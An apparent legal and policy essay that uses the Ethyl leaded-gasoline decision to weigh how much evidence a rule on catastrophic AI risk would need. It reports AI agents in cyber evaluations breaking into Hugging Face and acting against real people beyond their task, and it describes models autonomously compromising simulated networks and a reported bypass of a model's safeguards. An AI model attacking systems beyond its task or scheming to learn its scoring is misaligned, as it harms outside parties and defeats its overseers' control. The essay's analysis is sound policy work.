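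In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court again stressed deference to agencies. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. The D.C. Circuit faulted the board's environmental study, more than 3,600 pages long, for not examining the additional drilling and refining that the line might cause. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Kavanaugh distinguished the case from *Loper Bright* because Congress had left the board to decide how much detail to include and how far to follow indirect effects. He repeated the phrase from *Baltimore Gas* that courts should be "most deferential" when agencies make predictions or scientific judgments of this kind. The statute only required the board to study environmental effects, not to prevent them, so the case is weaker support for an agency that restricts an industry.

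### Major questions

An agency can have excellent evidence of danger and still lose in court because Congress never gave it the power it claims. That risk has grown since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court rejected an EPA plan to cut carbon dioxide from power plants. The EPA had based its limits partly on shifting electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. Chief Justice Roberts applied the major-questions doctrine, under which an agency that claims unusually great economic or political power must, in "extraordinary cases", show that Congress clearly authorized it.

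In November 2026 the Court confirmed that the major questions doctrine is a rule for interpreting statutes. Freedom Bunker's *No Such Thing* (2026) quotes the Court's order in a dispute about a border wall in Texas, in which the justices wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'constitutional' major-questions claim". The doctrine therefore affects the part of *Ethyl* about what Congress allowed, but does not directly affect how much evidence of danger an agency needs.

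The major questions doctrine would probably not have changed the result in *Ethyl*. Congress plainly had lead in mind when it gave the EPA power over fuel additives, and the rule cost little. An agency that uses an old statute against a danger Congress did not foresee is much more vulnerable to the doctrine. Greenhouse gas regulation, the largest application of *Ethyl* so far, raises that problem.

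### From lead to greenhouse gases

In 1999 a group of private organizations asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars under section 202 of the Clean Air Act. The EPA refused in 2003, saying that it lacked the authority and that acting would be unwise anyway because of scientific uncertainty and the President's other climate policies. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, who had written the plurality opinion in the Benzene case, held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. The EPA therefore had to base its decision on whether they endanger health or welfare. It could decline to decide only if the uncertainty was too profound for a reasoned judgment.

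In its December 2009 endangerment finding, the EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases in the atmosphere endanger public health and welfare, and that new vehicles contribute to the problem. It relied largely on assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the National Research Council and the federal government's climate research programme. It also cited *Ethyl* for the view that it could act before all the predicted harm had occurred.

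The D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the finding in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). Industry groups and several states argued that the science was too uncertain and that the EPA should have specified the concentration at which greenhouse gases become dangerous. The judges replied that the statute is precautionary and does not require a numerical threshold. They quoted Wright's rule on probability and severity. They also rejected the complaint that the EPA had relied on other bodies' reviews of the research, writing that the agency did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" each time. The Supreme Court declined to review this part of the decision.

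*Coalition* made *Ethyl* more useful as a precedent by applying Wright's reasoning to the 1977 wording and to a global problem. But it did not test the most uncertain part of his rule, on small probabilities of enormous harm, because the EPA considered it very likely that human activity had caused most of the recent warming, and some effects were already visible.

### The repeal of February 2026

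In August 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw the finding, arguing in part that climate science was too uncertain to support it. For this argument it relied on a report by five outside scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, a federal district court ruled on 30 January 2026 that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, including its requirements for open meetings and balanced membership. On 12 February the EPA announced its final rule, which repealed the finding and all greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. The agency no longer used the argument about uncertain science.

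The final rule rests mainly on legal grounds. The EPA now reads section 202 as covering only pollution with local or regional effects. It also argues that new American vehicles emit too little to contribute to a danger, and that regulating their emissions would be costly and futile. Under the major-questions doctrine, it adds, Congress would have had to authorize such rules more clearly. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) points out that the claim about small emissions is itself a scientific conclusion. This seems right, so the EPA may still need deference to its technical judgment even though it presents the repeal as a matter of law.

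The strongest objection to the EPA's reading of the statute is that the Supreme Court rejected it in *Massachusetts*. A Volokh Conspiracy contributor had drafted a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, arguing for the reading the EPA now adopts. But he finds the agency's attempts to get around *Massachusetts* "wholly unpersuasive". *Loper Bright* does not help the EPA much, because the Court did not defer to the agency in 2007 and ruled against the EPA on text the Court considered clear. The Court also considered whether to hesitate before finding that Congress had granted so much power, and decided not to.

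The challengers also object to the procedure. E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* reports their complaint that the EPA used modelling and analysis on which the public never had a chance to comment. Much of the dispute concerns the modelling behind the claim that regulation would be futile. Wilkey made a similar complaint in *Ethyl* on behalf of the lead companies, but here it helps the environmental groups. In *Huntsman*, the EPA reopened comments when a late study appeared, so the comparison does not favour the agency. In April 2026 the challengers petitioned it to reopen comments in this case too.

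### The lawsuits

Seventeen health and environmental organizations sued in the D.C. Circuit on 18 February 2026, the day the EPA published the rule. Twenty-four states and about a dozen cities and counties followed on 19 March. West Virginia, Kentucky and 23 other states asked to join the case on the EPA's side. Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) reports that in May some of the challengers asked the court to order the EPA to complete the record. In July some asked for a 30-day pause so that the agency could act on their petitions. The EPA opposed both requests.

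Eighteen young people filed a separate challenge and asked the court to suspend the repeal while the case continued. They claimed that the repeal violated their rights under the Fifth Amendment and a law protecting religious freedom (Climate Litigation Database, *Venner v. EPA*, 2026). The other challengers took no position on the request. A D.C. Circuit panel denied the request on 5 October (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*, 2026).

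*Venner v. EPA*, a page by Our Children's Trust, which represents the young people, reports that the judges said only that the request did not meet the strict standard for a stay. They did not rule on the merits, and the parties still had to submit their main briefs. The order therefore does not indicate what the court thinks of *Ethyl*, *Massachusetts* or the EPA's evidence.

Many observers expect the Supreme Court to make the final decision. Jeff Holmstead of the law firm Bracewell said that a victory before a friendly panel might be "the worst possible outcome" for the administration (Bracewell, 2026). He was suggesting that an early win could make it harder to get the case heard by the Supreme Court, as officials want. None of the five justices in the *Massachusetts* majority is still on the Court.

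### Rulings that would change *Ethyl*

The EPA could win or lose this case without any effect on the precedent. What matters is the reason the judges give.

| Possible ruling | Effect on the greenhouse-gas finding | Effect on *Ethyl* |
|---|---|---|
| The repeal conflicts with *Massachusetts* | The finding returns | None |
| The EPA used modelling without allowing comment | The finding returns, but the EPA can try again | None |
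| Section 202 does not cover global pollution | The finding stays repealed | Loses its largest application but still applies to pollutants such as lead |
| American vehicles contribute too small a share | The finding stays repealed | Little, because Wright never said how large a share must be |
| A source must be dangerous by itself | The finding stays repealed | Rejects the argument from total exposure |
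| "Endanger" means that harm must be probable | The finding probably fails or needs new support | Rejects Wright's rule on probability and severity |

Either of the last two rulings would conflict with *Ethyl*, so it would have to come from the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court, not a panel. The last is also unlikely in this case because the EPA dropped its argument about uncertain science and is not asking the judges to redefine danger.

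The argument about small emissions is a more realistic threat. In 2009 the EPA estimated that the vehicles covered by section 202 produced about 4 percent of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions, well below the air's share of blood lead in the tracer experiment. Wright had accepted that a minimal contribution would not justify regulation, so judges could decide that 4 percent is too little without rejecting his reasoning. But they might instead apply the "in and of itself" test that Ethyl proposed for lead, and ask whether American vehicles would endanger anyone if they were the only source of greenhouse gases. That test would fit badly with the words "contribute to" in section 202.

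The futility argument has some basis in *Ethyl*, because Wright thought the separate effect of exhaust was relevant to whether controlling gasoline would do any good. But he treated the existence of a danger as a distinct question. Section 211 also says the Administrator "may" control a fuel additive, whereas section 202 says he "shall" set standards once he makes an endangerment finding. An agency acting under section 202 therefore has less discretion to acknowledge a danger and then decline to regulate it.

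A ruling that section 202 does not reach global pollution would have the largest practical consequences. The Harvard programme warns that it would prevent future administrations from regulating greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. Under *Chevron*, a later EPA could sometimes have returned to its old reading, but after *Loper Bright* a court's reading stands until the courts or Congress change it. The Volokh Conspiracy post points out that companies could also face federal lawsuits over their greenhouse-gas emissions again, which the administration might not welcome. The Supreme Court blocked those suits in 2011 because the Clean Air Act already covered the subject, and that reason would no longer hold.

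The same legal question may also reach the courts through power plant rules. Mondaq's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules, Punts Questions Of Broader Authority* (2026) describes a repeal that the EPA published on 17 September 2026 and justified largely by cost and technical feasibility. Mostly Democratic states challenged the repeal on 1 October (Setty, *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules*, 2026). However, judges could decide that case without considering what "endanger" means.

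The EPA has also proposed to withdraw its 2015 findings on power plants, using much the same reasoning as for vehicles. It had received more than 165,000 comments by the time the comment period closed in November, according to Hassanein in *Split over EPA’s proposal to drop greenhouse gas rules for power plants*. The attorneys general of 22 states, who oppose the proposal, cited a 2025 report in which the National Academies projected that climate change would become more severe with every additional ton of emissions. If the EPA responds to that evidence only with arguments about its authority, judges may again not need to reconsider how much proof of danger the Clean Air Act requires.

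## The evidence on catastrophic AI harm compared with the evidence on lead

When the EPA made its greenhouse-gas finding in 2009, some effects of warming were already visible. AI has not caused any known catastrophe, such as a pandemic that somebody started with a chatbot's help or an attack by AI agents that left millions of people without power. In that sense, there is no observed injury from frontier AI. The lead companies said the same about exhaust, and Reserve could say it about the fibres in Lake Superior, but the three situations are less alike than this similarity suggests.

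### Three gaps behind "no observed injury"

Both sides in *Ethyl* accepted that lead was harmful and that people were exposed to it, but the evidence didn't settle how much of the lead in people's blood came from exhaust. In *Reserve Mining*, people were swallowing the fibres, but the harm from them was a hypothesis. Nobody has seen AI cause a catastrophe, or seen the whole sequence of events that would lead to one.

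| Case | What people knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in gasoline | The harm, and that people were exposed | How much of the exposure came from exhaust |
| *Reserve Mining* | That people were exposed | Whether swallowing the fibres causes cancer |
| AI catastrophe | Some steps that could lead to it | Whether anyone, or any AI system, could complete all the steps, and how bad the result would be |

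The third gap is wider for some catastrophes than for others. Pandemics have killed millions of people, so if somebody used an AI model to make a known virus, only the model's part in the harm would be new. That makes this case closer to lead than a disaster caused by AI systems that people could no longer control. Such a disaster has no precedent, so almost everything about it has to be inferred.

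People who study these risks usually begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause a disaster and what steps they would have to complete. Like the EPA's calculation for lead, a threat model shows that harm is possible if certain assumptions hold, and its result can depend heavily on those assumptions. The EPA's highest estimate was about four times its lowest, and threat models can be far more sensitive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster requires five independent steps. The chance that all five succeed is 1 in 3,125 if each step has a 20 percent chance of success, and about 1 in 98, or 32 times as high, if each has a 40 percent chance.

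So a threat model is weak evidence until somebody tests its steps. AI researchers have tested some of them.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best experiment so far on a single step is a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, help beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without LLMs.

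The participants worked on five tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had no teacher and no written procedures. The LLM group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference was not significant.

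The models may have helped a little. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the LLM group than in the internet group reached the step. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so LLMs could have done anything from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

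The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. The researchers calculated that if LLMs had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Wright remarked that false negatives are more likely than false positives. He applied this badly to the surveys of blood lead, but it fits this trial well. Random assignment also addresses the main flaw of those surveys, because the trial's two groups did not differ systematically in background, as people near highways and people far from them might.

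*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both numbers and expected a large difference that did not appear. The EPA's calculation probably also overestimated the effect of city air.

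One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on skills that people can only learn with their hands. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another explanation, which is that many participants chose the wrong materials or method. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them finished the task. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method, so up to 41 percent of those who could have succeeded did.

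The models in the trial often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is therefore less reassuring about current models. But the finding does not show that novices with a 2026 model would succeed, because the 29 people who chose correctly may also have been the most capable in the laboratory. Finding out would require repeating the trial with current models.

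The models already help a great deal with computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight biosecurity-relevant problem sets. On three of the four sets that experts also completed, the novices with LLMs did better than the experts. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes from the two studies that LLMs may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus, although accurate guidance does not show that a novice would succeed with it.

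Like the Albany prison experiment, the trial had a controlled exposure and a comparison group, and it had many more subjects. But the Albany researchers measured lead in blood, which was the EPA's concern, while the novice trial covered only some of the steps in an attack. It left out getting the materials, setting up a laboratory and everything an attacker would have to do afterwards. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might need less help. In an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, one of the people who ran the trial calls such studies "first among equals" and expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run.

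### Simulated attacks on computer networks

A capability evaluation tests which tasks, including dangerous ones, an AI model can do under controlled conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can take them over without human help.

AISI announced the first complete success in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the Anthropic model as a step up in a field that was already moving quickly. The model completed the 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a month later a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved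 a second network.

AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| Simulated network | Date of report | Model | Successful runs |
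|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

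Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months preparing the test, and the models solved it the first time it was used. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised AISI. So experts on AI risk do not always overestimate what models can do. The forecasters of the laboratory trial did, but AISI seems to have underestimated it.

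Like the Albany experiment, the AISI tests may overstate the danger in some ways and understate it in others. The simulated network had automated protection but nobody monitoring it, the company's usual safeguards on the models were off, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. But a larger budget or a human guide might have made the models more effective.

AISI wants people to read its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' skill, since AISI did not try everything that might improve it, but the setup error made this test easier than planned. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the design, was more cautious. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as writing that the results do not prove that "AI can reliably compromise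 any hardened organization today". He also saw no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

These evaluations narrow the third gap in one respect, by providing strong evidence that a model can get through a fairly well protected network on its own. They provide no evidence about whether anyone will use a model this way, how real defenders would respond, or how an intrusion would grow into a catastrophe.

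### Incidents outside the simulations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation would score them.

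AISI had its own incident during one of its cyber evaluations, when agents "took sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task", according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools a real attacker would have, and they misused it in a small number of runs. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. It described the incident as one of several across the sector.

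Whether these events count as observed injury depends on what a rule is for. If a rule is meant to stop AI agents from breaking into other people's computers during tests, the Hugging Face breach is the harm it addresses, and investigators have traced the breach to its source. If a rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe, the breach is a precursor incident, a real event that shows part of the predicted path to that catastrophe. It is now much harder than it was before 2026 to doubt that agents would attack a real company without being told to.

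A precursor can change an estimate considerably without making the disaster likely. In the invented example with five steps, if an incident shows for certain that one step can happen, the chance of all five rises fivefold, from 1 in 3,125 to 1 in 625. An incident also gives little information about how severe a catastrophe would be.

The closest equivalents to the AI incidents in the lead record are the studies of people who worked in traffic. Wright treated these studies as an early warning, and Wilkey treated them as unrepresentative. Both arguments also apply here. The agents were taking part in hacking tests, so they were more likely than an office chatbot to attack something. The incidents show that such behaviour occurs, but not how often. Estimating the rate would require knowing how many similar runs ended without trouble, and usually only the organization that ran them has that number.

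### Marginal risk and total exposure

Many sceptics of AI rules say that the only risk that counts is the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools, known as its marginal risk. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand "the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote him in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) as an example of a view they oppose.

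A marginal risk test asks how much one source adds to the risk from existing sources. It resembles Ethyl's argument that lead from exhaust had to be dangerous "in and of itself", but differs because it takes the other sources into account. This makes it close to Wright's requirement that exhaust be a significant part of the total. In his example, a person gets half of a dangerous level of lead from food and half from the air. The lead from the air makes the whole difference between safety and danger, so a marginal test would have supported the lead rule.

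The comparison with lead is limited because lead from different sources adds up in the blood and information often doesn't. Someone who has read a procedure in a textbook gains little from reading it again in a chatbot's answer. The novice trial included an internet group to avoid attributing the textbook's contribution to the chatbot. It found no marginal effect on its main measure, though it could have missed one. But AI models can also supply things that no textbook does, such as correction of a beginner's mistakes or the labour of hundreds of agents. These add to what an attacker already has, much as lead from exhaust added to lead from food.

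The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new model makes a certain kind of attack 10 percent more likely to succeed than the previous model did. A company could truthfully say that each release added only a small risk, but after ten releases the attack would be 2.6 times as likely to succeed as before the first one. Wright's remark about the fifteenth sleeping pill in an overdose applies here. The solution is to compare models with a world that has no LLMs, as Hong and colleagues did.

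A regulator probably needs both approaches, because total exposure is the better guide to whether people are in danger, but marginal risk better indicates whether restricting one company's model would make them safer. If criminals could switch to an equally capable model that anyone can download, a restriction might achieve little even though the danger was real. Casado's demand to understand marginal risk before acting is stricter than either approach requires. In 1973, the EPA did not have a reliable figure for exhaust's share of blood lead, and the share is still uncertain.

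### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The argument about marginal risk is part of a wider dispute over how much evidence lawmakers should have before they regulate AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced models, and said that policy "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him in a letter that there was little scientific evidence of such harm.

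In the same year, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, argued that if governments want "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues replied that such a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased by researchers studying what is easy to measure and companies disclosing what suits them. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on why. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 authors did not disclose in the article their ties to companies that regulation might affect.

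Calls for more evidence on AI have been compared to statements that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests once made to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair warning, and Robert Kehoe's long defence of leaded gasoline would have been another good example. But scientists with honest doubts also ask for more evidence. Charles Powell, the federal workplace-health official who doubted the EPA's case, had no obvious interest in selling lead. The comparison can justify checking who paid for a study, but it can't show that a particular risk is real.

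Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Process rules might require developers to register models, report incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. The paper concedes that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argues that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. It lists 15 such measures.

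By this definition the EPA's lead rule was substantive, so Casper and colleagues ask for less than the EPA required. They consider the cost of registration negligible, and they are probably right. Some of their other measures could cost more. According to METR, the novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. A government that required a similar study for every model would impose a real burden.

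Both sides have also moved closer together. In 2025, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a follow-up in *Science* by Bommasani and 19 colleagues, argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as draw on it. The two sides still disagree about how much proof a restriction needs while that evidence is being collected.

Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, also led the working group that Newsom set up after his veto. Its report on frontier AI policy, published in June 2025, treated modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm. Wright had accepted projections and preliminary results in much the same way. A month earlier, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's background paper for legislators, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025),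 had called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic. Since the intrusions of 2026, attacks by AI agents on real companies are no longer remote, but nobody has yet observed a catastrophe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a more basic objection in their book *AI Snake Oil*. They think estimating the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence is not meaningful, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". The forecasts of the novice trial support them to some extent. Experts and practised forecasters were far off in predicting the result of a defined experiment that ended within months, so there is little reason to trust their figures for an unprecedented event.

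The objection applies less to Wright's opinion than to the formula p × H ≥ T, because he never put a number on the risk from lead. But he could draw on long experience of lead poisoning when he called the risk significant, and nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that a single headline probability of disaster is poor evidence, but it may still be possible to say something useful about the steps towards one. The forecasts of the trial were wrong, but people found this out and could revise their views. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result.

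### Doses, changing models and private evidence

Researchers could relate a dose of lead to its effect, so the EPA could expect some benefit from every reduction. AI has no agreed unit of exposure. In the novice trial, people who used LLMs more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. On the Zero Energy network, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and the two newer models always succeeded, which looks more like a threshold than a gradual improvement. Halving the number of people who use a dangerous model might not halve the risk, since one capable attacker could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The EPA's gradual phase-down therefore has no obvious equivalent for AI.

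Lead was an easy case in this respect even among chemicals. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay that compares AI with toxic substances, points out that scientists have argued for decades about whether low doses of radiation and many chemicals do any harm. Their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude depending on the dose-response curve they assume. The essay also argues that some AI harms build up like small doses, for instance when software consistently ranks certain job applicants lower. Those harms deserve attention, but they are not evidence about catastrophic harm.

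Lead also stayed the same while people studied it, so the EPA could still use Kehoe's old experiments in 1973. But companies launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the novice trial, according to METR, and the models Hong and colleagues tested were out of date by the time they published their results. If an old model could already help a novice make a virus, a newer one probably can too, unless its developer has added better safeguards, but a finding that an old model could not help may not hold for its successor. A regulator who waits for rigorous proof of safety will usually get it for models that have already been replaced.

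METR's account proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. The author accepts that this works only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after a release. A company cannot recall the copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

The companies that an AI rule would restrict hold much of the evidence about the danger. Two of the studies in the lead record came from scientists at DuPont and Ethyl, but any university could measure lead in street air or in a child's blood. Outsiders usually need an AI developer's cooperation to study a frontier model with its safeguards off, and they can see records of what its agents did inside the company only if the company releases them. Casper and colleagues add that companies have a reason not to write down dangers at all, because lawyers can later use the documents against them in court.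 The essay on chemicals describes how toxicologists at DuPont found, around 1961, that low doses of the compounds now called forever chemicals seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. A regulator that cannot demand test results and incident records from AI companies may find little evidence of danger even if the danger exists.

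## A frontier AI rule tested against the decision

A federal agency that ordered AI companies to hand over their test results, or to hold back a model, would have to defend the order in court. Its lawyers could rely on *Ethyl* if five premises were true:

1. A statute authorizes the agency to act on danger, without waiting for harm.
2. The predicted harm is probable enough and severe enough to count as a danger under that statute.
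3. The record gives the agency a rational basis for its prediction.
4. The agency explains how it got from the evidence to the prediction, and answers its critics.
5. The remedy fits the uncertainty, as the gradual reduction of lead did.

Wright noted that the EPA had chosen a gradual reduction, though he did not treat the remedy as a separate legal test. Section 211 also required an extra finding before a ban, so judges would probably ask more of an agency that chose a harsh remedy.

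### Premise 1: a statute that authorizes action on danger

As of December 2026, Congress has not given any agency this power over frontier AI. Without a statute, an executive order cannot create such a power over private companies. On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that lets companies show the government a powerful model before releasing it. The review is voluntary, although HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes it as backed by the threat of export controls.

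Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its supporters were still rewriting it in late November, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before new members take their seats in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory safety rules on frontier models, but describes the timing as uncertain while a Republican president can veto them.

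So the premise is false for now, and this is the most serious objection to using *Ethyl* for AI. Wright was interpreting a word that Congress had enacted with lead in mind, and no court can apply his reading to a statute that does not exist. The best reply is that the argument is conditional. Congress could supply the missing premise in a sentence, and the other four premises would then matter a great deal. An agency could also look for authority in an older law, but a general AI rule based on one would invite a major-questions challenge. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried applying an older law to a single company.

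### The Fable restriction

Anthropic's Mythos 5 model is good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and the company let only selected partners use it. Anthropic offered the public Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

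The Commerce Department often sends such private letters, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

The two sides disagreed about the facts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. By his account, a company that both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it refused. Sacks claimed that the technique made a cyber weapon usable. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's response for the order.

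Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a different account. The company said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the model had found a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. If these facts are right, this is a good argument about marginal risk.

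Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, complains that the government produced no report of an expert evaluation. That is a fair criticism of what officials disclosed, but they may have kept a written assessment secret. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company.

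On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Under the test in *Ethyl*, the letter would almost certainly have failed. Even critics of the EPA's studies could read them and explain their objections, whereas Lutnick gave judges nothing to check his conclusion against. The government's best defence is urgency, since a method for turning a public model into a hacking tool could spread within hours, while lead builds up in people over months and years. Urgency would excuse officials for acting before they took comments, but not for giving no reasons later, and in mid-July Londoño was still complaining that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous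 to release.

### Why courts could hardly review it

No one could bring an ordinary challenge to the rule because section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control functions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that require notice and comment and let judges review an agency's reasoning. Neither of section 4821's two exceptions covers a licence requirement like this one.

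A company can still argue that the department acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers, but such claims rarely succeed. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit described such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The leading example is the same court's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). The Commerce Department had restricted exports to a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China, because it concluded that the mill used forced labour. The mill denied this and argued that the department had cited no specific facts. The judges declined to examine the evidence or the department's explanation because Congress had ruled out that kind of review. A challenger has to show that the agency violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute.

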